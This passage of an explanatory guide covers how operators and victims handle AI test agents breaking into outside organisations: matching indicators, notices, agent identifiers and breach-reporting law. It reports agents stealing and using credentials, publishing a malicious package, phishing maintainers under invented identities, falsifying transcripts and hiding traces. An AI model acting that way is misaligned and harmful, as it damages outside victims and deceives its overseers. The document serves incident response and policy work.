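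Only the issuer of a credential should check whether it works. An investigator who logs in with someone else's password is gaining unauthorised access, even if they mean well, and adds a misleading entry to the victim's logs. Investigators also should not paste credentials into an outside AI service for analysis. Hugging Face noted that running the analysis on its own machines kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

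### When to say "probably the same"

There is no agreed threshold, but the July exchange suggests a workable scale:

| Wording | Suggested minimum | Evidence in July |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly the same | One shared indicator that other people could also have | Two credentials already replaced |
| Probably the same | Two or more indicators from different sources, at least one of them private, and times that fit | The hostname and the storage account as well |
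| The same | Specific actions in the agent's records that appear in the server logs at the same times | The later comparison of the agents' logs with Hugging Face's records |

An operator should preserve its records and pause the run as soon as a match seems possible, because a false alarm wastes only some computing time. It should also tell the affected organisation at that stage, and say how uncertain the match is. The affected organisation should keep searching for other intruders until the operator's records account for everything it has found.

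Investigators can record doubt in a log, with an entry for each match. An entry should state who found the indicator and where, who else could have produced it, and what evidence would show that the match is wrong. It should also distinguish server logs from an agent's own writing, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. An early entry for Quay might read: "The leaked token is in both records. Nine other logins used it. The match is wrong if Larch's login time doesn't fit. I rate the match as possible." When the login times arrive, the investigator should add a new dated entry and leave the old one unchanged. A reviewer can then see what each company knew on a given day, which helps if someone later asks why a notice went out late.

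### Security contacts and law enforcement

Direct contact between security teams is the fastest channel and the one that worked in July. Many companies list a security address on their websites, some in a standard file called security.txt. The person who reads that mailbox needs to be able to reach the investigators. During an incident, questions from worried customers should also go to the investigators, because a customer may hold evidence without realising it.

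Police can help most when nobody knows who the operator is. They may be able to compel a cloud host or storage platform to hand over account records, and they may have reports from several victims of the same intruder. They are less useful for comparing indicators quickly, and an operator that fears prosecution may say less once police are involved.

Hugging Face said in its 16 July statement that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but did not name an agency. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* carries a Reuters account that cites a person familiar with the matter and names the FBI. Hugging Face had contacted the bureau before OpenAI alerted it. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation, and the bureau declined to comment. Reuters does not credit the FBI with connecting the two companies.

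The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Withdrawing it would not necessarily end an investigation, because prosecutors in the United States decide whether to bring charges.

### Agencies and information-sharing bodies

National cyber agencies, such as CISA in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain, accept reports of cyber incidents whether or not AI was involved. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for companies that want to share information about AI-related incidents voluntarily. An agency can warn other possible victims without naming the company that reported the incident, which is useful when an AI agent has reached several organisations.

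Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which member companies exchange indicators. Banks and hospitals have well-established ones. But an AI developer and the company its agent enters will often belong to different centres, or to none. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, which was still a proposal when Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) wrote about detecting AI attackers.

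The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in advanced AI. That could help one developer warn another that its tests may have the same fault. But Hugging Face was not a member, and neither are most of the organisations an agent might enter, so a victim would need a member to pass on its question.

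Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose filling the gap with an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would combine signals from AI developers, cloud hosts and similar companies worldwide. They also want a standard format for alerts about agents. The format seems easier to achieve than the exchange, and would help even when companies contact each other directly. The exchange would need to persuade companies to take part, which the group acknowledges is a problem. A developer may be glad to report a criminal customer but hesitate when the incident involves its own agent, as the July one did.

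The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the intrusion as incident 1604 and links it to 12 published reports. Researchers can use the database to compare incidents, but it relies on what companies and journalists have already made public, so it can't help two companies discover that they share an incident.

### Agent identifiers

Matching would be much easier if an agent carried a label that named its operator. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent identifiers for this purpose, with three parts:

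- a lasting identifier for each agent, ideally one that the recipient can verify cryptographically
- a description of the agent, including who is responsible for it, which model it uses and what it has permission to do
- a registry that issues identifiers, confirms that they are valid and cancels them when necessary

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer. An attacker hijacks the agent, which starts asking for a patient's old records. The insurer sees that this is outside the agent's declared permissions, blocks it and calls the hospital named in the agent's identifier. It also warns other healthcare companies to watch for the same agent. In such a case, tracing the agent to the hospital could take only minutes.

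The example depends on the agent presenting its identifier, and the July agents would have had little reason to. OpenAI didn't intend them to contact outside services. They used other people's machines and logged in with other people's tokens, so an identifier attached to the original agent would probably not have reached Hugging Face, which would have seen an ordinary user's credentials.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge such limits. An agent that works through a web browser may look just like a person. Attackers can steal, forge or keep changing identifiers, and an agent running on an attacker's own machines will usually have none. Mittelsteadt's group argues that a missing identifier would itself be a useful warning. That is plausible for an insurer that requires every agent to carry one, but much less so for a site like Hugging Face, where ordinary scripts download files all day.

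Several technical formats for identifying agents are competing, with no clear winner, and systems that work inside one company are much weaker between companies. Current proposals are better at verifying who operates an agent than what the agent is allowed to do. But to match incidents, an affected organisation most needs the operator's name. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, which lets operators sign their agents' web requests, already provides something like this, although it does not always distinguish one agent from another.

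An operator could do more by labelling its test network than by relying on the agent. It could send all outgoing test traffic through a few fixed addresses, publish those addresses with a security contact, and record which run used which address. This would have been most useful in the Claude incidents, where a victim who noticed the activity could have looked up the address and called the contact. It would have helped less with OpenAI's agents, because they switched to outside machines. The Artifactory hostname still reached Hugging Face's investigators despite those relays, and served as an unplanned identifier.

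## Notifying the organisations affected

In an ordinary breach, the company that was broken into finds out and then tells its customers. After a cross-organisation AI incident, the operator may be the first to know, and the organisation that needs to act may have no idea that anything happened. The operator's job is then to:

1. list everyone the agent reached, including those it reached through somebody else
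2. rank them by how much danger continues
3. find a contact at each one, and give that person a way to check that the notice is genuine
4. send a first notice before the facts are complete
5. send updates, and correct whatever turns out to be wrong

If there are several victims, the operator should go through steps 3 to 5 separately for each. Otherwise the first organisation has to wait until investigators have finished with the last.

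### Listing everyone the agent reached

The list of organisations to notify should come from the agent's recorded actions, not from its summary of what it did. It should cover every outside address, account, email recipient and upload, including failed attempts. Anthropic reported that its internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company. Before publishing its package on PyPI, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment processors to pay for a phone number. The attempt failed, but if the credentials were real, their owners need to know that an outsider had them.

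Indirect victims are the hardest to identify. The malicious package ran on 15 outside systems, none of which the model had chosen. An operator in this position might have little more than 15 network addresses and the times they made contact. A scanner often runs on a rented machine, so its address may identify a cloud host rather than the scanner's owner. If the host will not name its customer, the operator can ask it to forward the notice.

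The figure of fifteen may also be too low. If it counts only machines that sent something back, it leaves out any that ran the code without internet access. Many companies keep their own copies of public packages, in software like the Artifactory server that OpenAI ran, and these copies can remain after the original is removed. A public notice with the package's name and file hashes is probably the only way to reach those victims.

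The 15 owners may not all count as affected. A security vendor uses its scanner to run malicious code, so it has more or less agreed to run the package, but it has not agreed to lose credentials. Anthropic's July count of three organisations included the vendor whose credentials the model stole and used, but not the owners of the other 14 systems. In September Anthropic wrote that it had "notified all affected parties", which could mean only the organisations that Claude broke into or could also include the owners of those 14 systems. An operator should say which it means.

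### Ranking by continuing danger

The times in this table are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| Continuing danger | Example | First notice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could still use the access | A remote-control script left by Anthropic's internal research model; any stolen credential that still works | Within hours, on any day of the week |
| The agent copied private data, but no working access remains | The database rows that Opus 4.7 reached, once the company has replaced its credentials | The same day |
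| The agent's code ran, with no known further access | The other 14 systems that ran the package | As soon as the operator identifies the owner |
| The agent tried and failed | Most of the 9,000 scanned targets | Usually none, unless the attempt revealed an exposed credential |

Anthropic's July ranking of the incidents by impact is a useful start for deciding whom to notify first, but impact measures harm already done. The remote-control script may have caused little damage and could still warrant the first notification.

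### Reaching the right person

Anthropic sent notices on 27 July, three days after it found the incidents. They reached two of the three organisations, and Anthropic began helping those two repair the damage. On 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. It had presumably succeeded by September, when it said it had told everyone.

A message to a published address may go unread for weeks, particularly at a small company. The operator can then telephone, write to the company's directors, or ask the company's cloud host or a national cyber agency to pass on a message. Whoever issued a stolen credential may be able to cancel it without waiting for the owner. SANS describes a proposal for an independent Shared AI Findings Exchange that would, among other tasks, inform affected parties promptly. Such a body might have better contacts than a developer does.

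Even if the victim never replies, the operator should not go back into the victim's system to clean up. Deleting the agent's script would require a second unauthorised entry and could destroy evidence. The hosting provider may be able to isolate the machine instead.

The notice also has to be believable, because a stranger who writes that a company has been hacked and must change its passwords at once sounds like a fraudster. The sender should leave out links and attachments, never ask for a password, and invite the recipient to call back on a number published elsewhere.

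### What the first notice should contain

The recipient needs to know what to revoke or disconnect, and that should come first. The rest of the notice should give:

- the times of the activity, in UTC
- the systems and accounts involved
- indicators that the recipient can search for
- any data that the agent read, copied, changed or deleted
- how certain the operator is of each point
- a named contact, and the time of the next update

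In the invented case, Larch confirmed on 20 March that its agent had entered Quay's systems, but did not call until 23 March. It could have sent this on the first day:

> **Security notice from Larch to Quay, 20 March, 17:00 UTC, reference L-31.** An AI agent that Larch was testing logged in to Quay's systems without permission on 2 March. We found this today, and have stopped the test and preserved its records. Please immediately revoke the access token ending in 7Qe4 and disable the account "route-sync2", which the agent created. Our records confirm that the agent logged in at 09:14 UTC from 203.0.113.40, opened the booking system, listed customer files and sent its last request at 11:52. It probably also downloaded one file with about 200 customers' names and delivery addresses. We have its request, but our copy of the reply is incomplete. We don't know whether anyone else has used the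 token. It was on a public web page, so please don't assume that every login with it was ours. To reach our incident lead, Martin Oakes, at any hour, please ring the switchboard number on Larch's website and quote the reference. We will send an update by 12:00 UTC tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

Quay had already found the strange account on 12 March, but Larch could not have known that, and a redundant instruction does little harm. The account name also helps show Quay that the notice is genuine and concerns the same incident.

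The notice doesn't explain why the agent did it. Early explanations of motive from OpenAI and Anthropic both needed correcting, and Anthropic partly blamed its wish to disclose quickly. Quay can revoke a token without knowing the agent's motive, so Larch can leave that question for later. The notice also doesn't say there is "no evidence of harm", because most of the evidence is in Quay's logs, which Larch hasn't seen.

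Updates can follow the staged pattern that regulators use, but at shorter intervals. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers commit to a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Those reports go to authorities, and an organisation with an intruder's account on its servers needs information much sooner. Daily updates make more sense until nobody can use the access. If Larch later finds that the agent downloaded three files rather than one, it should put the correction at the top of the next update, because Quay may already have told its customers that only one was downloaded.

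Larch should quickly give Quay an accurate list of those customers and should normally leave Quay to contact them. Quay has their contact details and may have a legal duty to inform them.

### Registries and cloud hosts

PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package long before Anthropic found the incident. Anthropic still notified the PyPI team and supplied indicators, which a registry can use to check whether it removed every version (the model had published three) and whether the same account uploaded anything else. When a package is still available, the operator should notify the registry first, because removing the package protects everyone who has not yet installed it.

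In the Modal case, the host and its customer each needed a notice, for different reasons. Modal said the agent had used a customer's application that was meant to run strangers' code and that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in. The agent did not affect any other customer's work. The customer needed to rebuild the application's container and check what the agent could have read there. Modal needed to cut off a machine that was attacking another company and confirm that the agent had not got any further.

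Careless wording in a notice can harm a host. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) presented the case as OpenAI's agents hacking a second company, although it quoted Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the host, Modal, saying the flaw was in the customer's code. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, likewise called Modal the second company affected. According to Fortune, Hugging Face revised its post to say that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". A private notice with the same mistake could have sent Modal's staff looking for a platform-wide breach. "Our agent took over one customer's container and used it to attack a third party" would have been accurate and hardly longer.

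OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it would continue to notify "service owners" directly about accounts its models had used. The accounts included the four on other services in the Hugging Face incident and a few more from other evaluations. Notifying the service is sensible when the operator has only a username. But the person who left a password exposed also has to stop using it everywhere else, which the service cannot do for them. An operator that notifies the service should ask it to confirm when it has told the account holder.

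### Reporting a flaw to its maker

OpenAI gave a different kind of notice to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. On 6 July, it told JFrog about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used to gain administrator access. After the July intrusion, OpenAI reported further flaws, and it says it worked with JFrog to reproduce them and check the fixes. Security researchers call this coordinated or responsible disclosure, and its long-established customs don't suit a breach.

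| | Reporting a flaw to its maker | Telling a victim about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A weakness in a product, whether or not anyone has used it | Events in one organisation's systems |
| What the recipient can do | Write a fix for all its customers | Revoke access, search its logs, warn its own customers |
| What to send | The affected version and how to reproduce the problem | Times, accounts, indicators and data touched |
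| Effect of secrecy | Protects users until a fix exists | Leaves the victim exposed |

People who find a security flaw in a product often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish it. But waiting that long to tell a company it has been breached would make it easier for another intruder to get in.

Anyone who reports a flaw that an agent has exploited should also have to state whom the agent reached by using it. Otherwise, the team may feel that reporting the flaw was enough to meet its duty to outsiders. OpenAI's report of 6 July was prompt and proper, but it did nothing for the people whose exposed Hugging Face tokens OpenAI's agents had used in May.

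One company can need both notices. Hugging Face, for example, was a victim, and the agents had also found unknown flaws in its software. Sometimes an agent gets into a victim's system through a flaw in a third company's product, and no fix is available yet. The operator can then give the victim a way to block the route and ask it to keep the technical details private until the maker has fixed the flaw. The operator should not ask the victim to keep quiet about the breach.

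### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was the operator in the third set of incidents disclosed that summer. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had to escape containment.

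In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and invented people to vouch for it. According to a summary from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, the agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under false names and made five file transfers. A suspicious outsider tested the code in a sandbox, which the agent was briefly able to access. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, which seems fair, though the sandbox access was still unauthorised.

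AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the same day. Before publishing, AISI contacted GitHub and other affected parties, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with. GitHub therefore heard within a week. Even a week's delay could have mattered to the maintainers, because a malicious file in someone's inbox stays dangerous until they know what it is.

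One of the people AISI contacted was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) says he found the malicious code and posted a warning. Two accounts run by the agent replied that he was wrong, and he began to wonder whether he had accused an innocent person. He stood by his warning, and assumed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

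Demir had no security team and no company logs to search. Someone in his position needs a much simpler notice covering who was behind the accounts, whether any file he opened was dangerous, and what to do about it. He might also want confirmation that he was right. The maintainers had particular reason to distrust such a message because they had just received emails from people who did not exist. An official notice through GitHub is easier to verify than an email from an unknown government institute, which is probably the best argument for notifying through a platform.

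Removing what the agent had left behind was also urgent. One agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. But the operator and the platform should save a copy before they delete anything, particularly because this agent had edited its earlier posts to look harmless. OpenAI likewise preserved the files its agents had stored on Organization 1 before they were removed.

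### Who should notify

The operator should normally notify the organisations affected, because it has the records and can stop the run. AISI did so in its own case. But the model's supplier may have fuller records than the operator. Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, which AISI warned might be less faithful than the original. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers in UK government hacking* adds that the smaller model writing the summaries for Mythos 5 apparently refused at one point to continue. Anthropic, which supplied the model, was therefore better placed to check whether the agent had planned to approach anyone else. A supplier in that position should search its records and pass any names it finds to the operator.

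Where a vendor built the test, as Irregular did for the Claude runs, the developer and the vendor may each expect the other to notify the affected organisations. Anthropic notified them on 27 July and gave Irregular formal notice the same day. Ideally, the developer should tell the vendor first, within hours, because the same fault may be affecting tests the vendor runs for other developers. Irregular did have other clients with incidents to announce. Anthropic says it conducted the review together with Irregular, so Irregular may have known about the incidents before the formal notice.

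A government operator may feel that it has reported the incident once it has told another part of government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop held by the US standards agency, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. An operator could do both thoroughly without anyone telling Demir.

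It is also less clear who checks on a government operator. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted law enforcement about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, and got no immediate answer. AISI could settle part of the question by publishing when it told each group. It may have more people to tell, since it has begun scanning about 40,000 older test runs for similar behaviour.

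### What contracts should settle in advance

The practices that Anthropic published for outside testers in August end with a monitor alerting a person and stopping the exercise. They do not cover who then contacts the outsider. AISI receives models under voluntary agreements with the developers, as Country News reported, and those agreements could include the same terms as a commercial contract. The useful ones are:

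- **Who calls.** One party leads, and another takes over if the first has not sent a notice within, say, 24 hours.
- **When the clock starts.** It should start at a credible match. If it starts at "confirmation", a cautious lawyer can postpone it indefinitely.
- **Shared faults.** The vendor must tell all its clients about a fault that could affect them, without naming the client that found it.
- **Confidentiality.** Neither party may use it to delay a notice or to withhold the records a victim needs.
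- **Reasoning records.** The supplier must search its full record when the operator has only a summary.
- **Retention.** Both parties keep transcripts and network logs for at least a year.

Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check which records of an agent's work would still be available after 90 days. Ninety days would have been too short for Anthropic's incidents. By 24 July, when the company identified the first of them, all records from before 25 April would already have been erased, including those of the January run that it found in August. Records of some of the April break-ins might have been erased too.

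The victims aren't party to any of these agreements, so they usually can't enforce them. A developer can partly make up for this by publishing its commitment, so that an organisation it notified late can at least hold it to what it published.

### Whether to notify at once or verify first

Verifying an incident before notifying outsiders protects them from false alarms. A mistaken notice wastes the recipient's staff time, and it can do worse damage if the recipient blames the wrong operator and stops looking for the real intruder. But waiting leaves working credentials in circulation and can leave the victim misunderstanding the incident. Hugging Face reported a crime to law enforcement. The Record quotes its chief executive as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", which he could say only after hearing from OpenAI.

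As an example with invented numbers, suppose Larch could either send Quay a full incident notice now or first spend a day finding out whether it is right. A wrong notice would waste 40 hours of Quay's work. If the notice is right and the stolen token still works, each day of waiting carries a 2% chance that somebody else uses the token and causes 5,000 hours of work, which is an expected 100 hours. If *p* is the probability that the notice is right, Larch should send it at once when 100*p* is greater than 40(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 29%.

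| Situation | Expected cost of a day's delay if the notice is right | Cost if the notice is wrong | Notify at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notice, token still works | 100 hours | 40 hours | 29% |
| Full notice, token already revoked | 2.5 hours | 40 hours | 94% |
| Short warning to replace one token | 100 hours | 1 hour | 1% |

The second row assumes that revoking the token cuts the daily risk from 2% to 0.05%. Larch then has time to check, because little will get worse overnight. The third row matters most in practice. Replacing one token is so little trouble for Quay that Larch should request it on suspicion alone and work out the rest afterwards.

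OpenAI's request to Hugging Face on 20 July was a warning of this kind. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar (2026) credited Anthropic with auditing itself and disclosing what it found, but thought the timeline "leaves room for improvement". The weekend was probably the easiest part to improve, because Anthropic could have sent a warning about any stolen credentials on Friday 24 July and prepared the full notices over the weekend.

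## Legal deadlines for notification and reporting

Larch's call to Quay was good practice, but breach-notification laws probably didn't require it. Data-breach and cybersecurity laws mostly require reports from the organisation whose systems or data an intruder reached. Newer AI laws require developers to report only serious incidents, and many intrusions don't meet the definitions. Quay could therefore have three days to file a report while Larch has no legal duty to file one.

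### Who must report, and when

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation in charge of personal data, to a data-protection authority | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the breach | In force |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation, to the people concerned | Without undue delay | Becoming aware of a breach likely to put them at high risk | In force |
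| California's breach law | Business that owns the data, to residents, and to the attorney general if over 500 are affected | 30 days for residents, then 15 more for the attorney general | Discovering the breach or hearing of it | In force |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Larger companies in listed sectors, to a national cyber authority | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | Becoming aware of a significant incident | In force through national laws |
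| SEC rule | Companies listed in the US, to investors | Four business days | Deciding that the incident is material | In force |
| CIRCIA | Critical-infrastructure companies, to CISA | 72 hours | Reasonably believing that an incident occurred | Waiting for a final rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Under the code, becoming aware of the model's involvement | In force, but no fines until 2 August |
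| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has the broadest definition of an incident among these laws. It covers any security breach that leads to unauthorised access to personal data, or to its loss or alteration, whether or not anyone meant harm. A company must report a breach to the authority unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. EU regulators treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data was compromised, and they allow a short investigation first. The first report can be incomplete. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the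 deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. That bill is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026, and a company should check whether it has become law before relying on either deadline.

California's law is much narrower. It covers a person's name only when combined with sensitive information, such as a social security or bank account number, and a username or email address only when combined with a password that opens an online account. The 30-day limit took effect at the start of 2026. Before then, businesses only had to notify people without unreasonable delay.

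NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive, so it binds companies only through national laws, and several countries, including France, missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. After becoming aware of a significant incident, a covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it could severely disrupt the company's services or cause considerable damage to others. For cloud companies and some other digital businesses, an EU regulation adds specific tests, such as whether the incident could have let someone take trade secrets.

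Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents within four business days. The period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. CIRCIA, a 2022 law, would require companies in critical sectors to report incidents to CISA, the national cyber agency, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. The calculations below assume that no final rule was in effect by July.

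### What counts as serious under the AI laws

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must track, document and report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
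- serious harm to property or the environment

The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets specific deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other kinds of harm. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with Article 55. It is also more useful than the Act here because it expressly mentions cyberattacks. The July 2026 amendments to the Act mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and left this reporting duty in place.

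SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a higher threshold for reporting. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

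New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. The main difference for reporting is that the RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

### How ignorance stops the clock

Nearly every deadline in the table runs from when the reporting organisation learns or decides something. This is reasonable for an ordinary breach, because an organisation can't report what it hasn't found. It works badly when the organisation that caused the incident has the evidence in its own archive but hasn't read it.

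Anthropic took 85 to 114 days to identify its models' April break-ins, and during that time it faced no deadline under the code of practice or SB 53. If it had searched its transcripts in May, it would have had to consider a report then. A developer that looks less carefully therefore faces fewer deadlines, at least until an outsider finds the incident.

Neither the GDPR nor NIS2 lets the affected organisation wait until it knows who was responsible. Hugging Face had to decide what it had to report to regulators a week before it learned that the intrusion came from an OpenAI test. Lowenstein Sandler warns that the operator's control of the main record also affects how organisations determine whether a breach occurred and when they send notices. For example, a company that cannot tell from its own logs whether an agent opened a customer file may report a breach that did not happen or miss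 one that did.

A notice from the operator can also start the victim's own reporting deadline. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them on 27 July. If one of them is subject to the GDPR, and the notice made it reasonably certain that the agent had read personal data, that company's report was due on 30 July. With a vague notice, the company would have to spend some of that time working out what was in the files. An operator therefore has a strong reason to list the affected data in its first message, even if the list is provisional.

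Some laws penalise organisations for failing to look for incidents. The US health-privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day an organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. If AI laws used the same test, a regulator could argue that Anthropic's reporting deadline started to run when a routine check would have shown live internet access in tests that should have had none. The EU AI Act may already allow a weaker version of this argument, because Article 55 requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them, and a developer can hardly do that if it never reads its transcripts.

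In *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), Fischer and Presta argue that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents, and that governments are demanding change. Operators largely do have this discretion, but victims have less of it, since their duties under data-breach law are older and much clearer.

### The rules applied to Hugging Face and OpenAI

The dates in this example depend on when each company became aware. Hugging Face had recognised the intrusion by 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July. The last column shows when a report would have been due if the definition was met and the law applied.

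| Rule | Does the event meet it? | Latest due date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (Hugging Face) | Probably, unless the risk to people was negligible | 16 July, 14:14 UTC |
| GDPR, Article 34 (Hugging Face) | Probably not, on the known facts | No fixed date |
| California's breach law (Hugging Face) | Probably not | 12 August for residents |
| NIS2 (Hugging Face) | Probably, if the company is covered | 14 July, 16 July and 16 August |
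| SEC rule (Hugging Face) | No, because it is not listed | 22 July, if it had judged the incident material on 16 July |
| CIRCIA (Hugging Face) | No, without a final rule | 16 July |
| AI Act and code (OpenAI) | Arguably | 25 July |
| SB 53 (OpenAI) | Probably not | 4 August |
| RAISE Act (OpenAI) | No, because it had not started | 23 July |

Under the GDPR, the duty to report depends on whether the agents reached personal data. The search-query metadata they read probably counts if it included usernames or network addresses, because the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. Stolen staff credentials could count too. But a few search records may pose too little risk to require a report, and the breach seems unlikely to have posed the high risk that would require telling the people affected. Hugging Face published its first statement on the latest day that its 72-hour deadline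 for reporting to the data protection authority could have expired. The timing may be a coincidence, and a public statement would not replace a report to the authority.

California's law would probably not apply to the same records, since usernames and searches are not on its list. The owner of a stolen token might have a case, because a token that opens an account works much like a password, but the law's wording is unclear on this. In one of the Claude incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took email addresses and chat histories from a company. That would be a personal data breach under the GDPR, but in California the company would owe notice only if it found something more sensitive in the chats.

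NIS2 fits the event better, because the agents downloaded four private code repositories, which may contain trade secrets, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster that ran Hugging Face's services. It is less certain that NIS2 covers Hugging Face, which would have to be large enough and count as a cloud provider or something similar. If it was covered in a country that had passed a law implementing NIS2, its early warning was due on 14 July, when its investigators had only just removed the intruder. The warning must indicate whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act. Hugging Face would reasonably have answered yes and then corrected that answer after 20 July.

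None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report Hugging Face's breach. The GDPR requires a report from whoever controlled the data when the breach happened, and the SEC's rule covers incidents on a listed company's own systems. JFrog is listed on the Nasdaq, but the agents exploited its software on OpenAI's server, not on JFrog's own systems.

OpenAI's most likely duty to report was under the AI Act. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure as the Act defines it. But Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, which might count as serious harm to property, and any unlawful access to personal data might breach a law that protects fundamental rights. The code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits best, and would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes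 that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article for a training company, is more doubtful that OpenAI had to report, but says that it did file a report, presumably about Hugging Face.

The incident lacked the injury and scale that SB 53 requires for most reportable incidents. Only the fourth kind, deception, requires no actual harm. OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message channel, and METR found small falsifications in some transcripts. The law exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it, but that exception might not apply because this test was designed to measure hacking. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the deception only if it judged that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could in good faith decide that it did not, and California would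 then receive no report that agents had taken over parts of another company's network.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an internal research model passed that threshold.

### How the start date changes the result

OpenAI's deadlines depend on when it knew of the incident, which could be disputed. Lowenstein Sandler repeats the press account that dates the discovery to the weekend of 18 July. If OpenAI's staff understood the evidence on Saturday 18 July, the code's five-day deadline fell on 23 July and SB 53's fifteen-day deadline on 2 August. A regulator would want to see the messages between staff before accepting either deadline.

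The takeover of OpenAI's package store might have triggered a separate reporting deadline. If the takeover counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and if staff knew the agents were responsible by 6 July, when OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, a report was due by 11 July. Hugging Face's data first leaked that day, so the AI Office could hardly have used the report to prevent the leak. But preparing it would have forced someone at OpenAI to explain the agents' behaviour before the tests resumed on 7 July, or soon afterwards.

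Lowenstein Sandler recommends rehearsing an incident in which the organisation does not immediately know that the activity came from its own systems. Organisations could usefully add a pause at each new piece of evidence to ask which notification deadlines have started. Staff should record the answer and the time, because a regulator may later ask why the organisation did not consider itself aware of the incident at that point.

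Reporting a crime doesn't satisfy any of these duties. A company that has contacted the FBI, as Hugging Face had, still has to report separately to data-protection and cyber authorities. A company with no office in the EU may have to notify the data-protection authority in each member state where affected people live.

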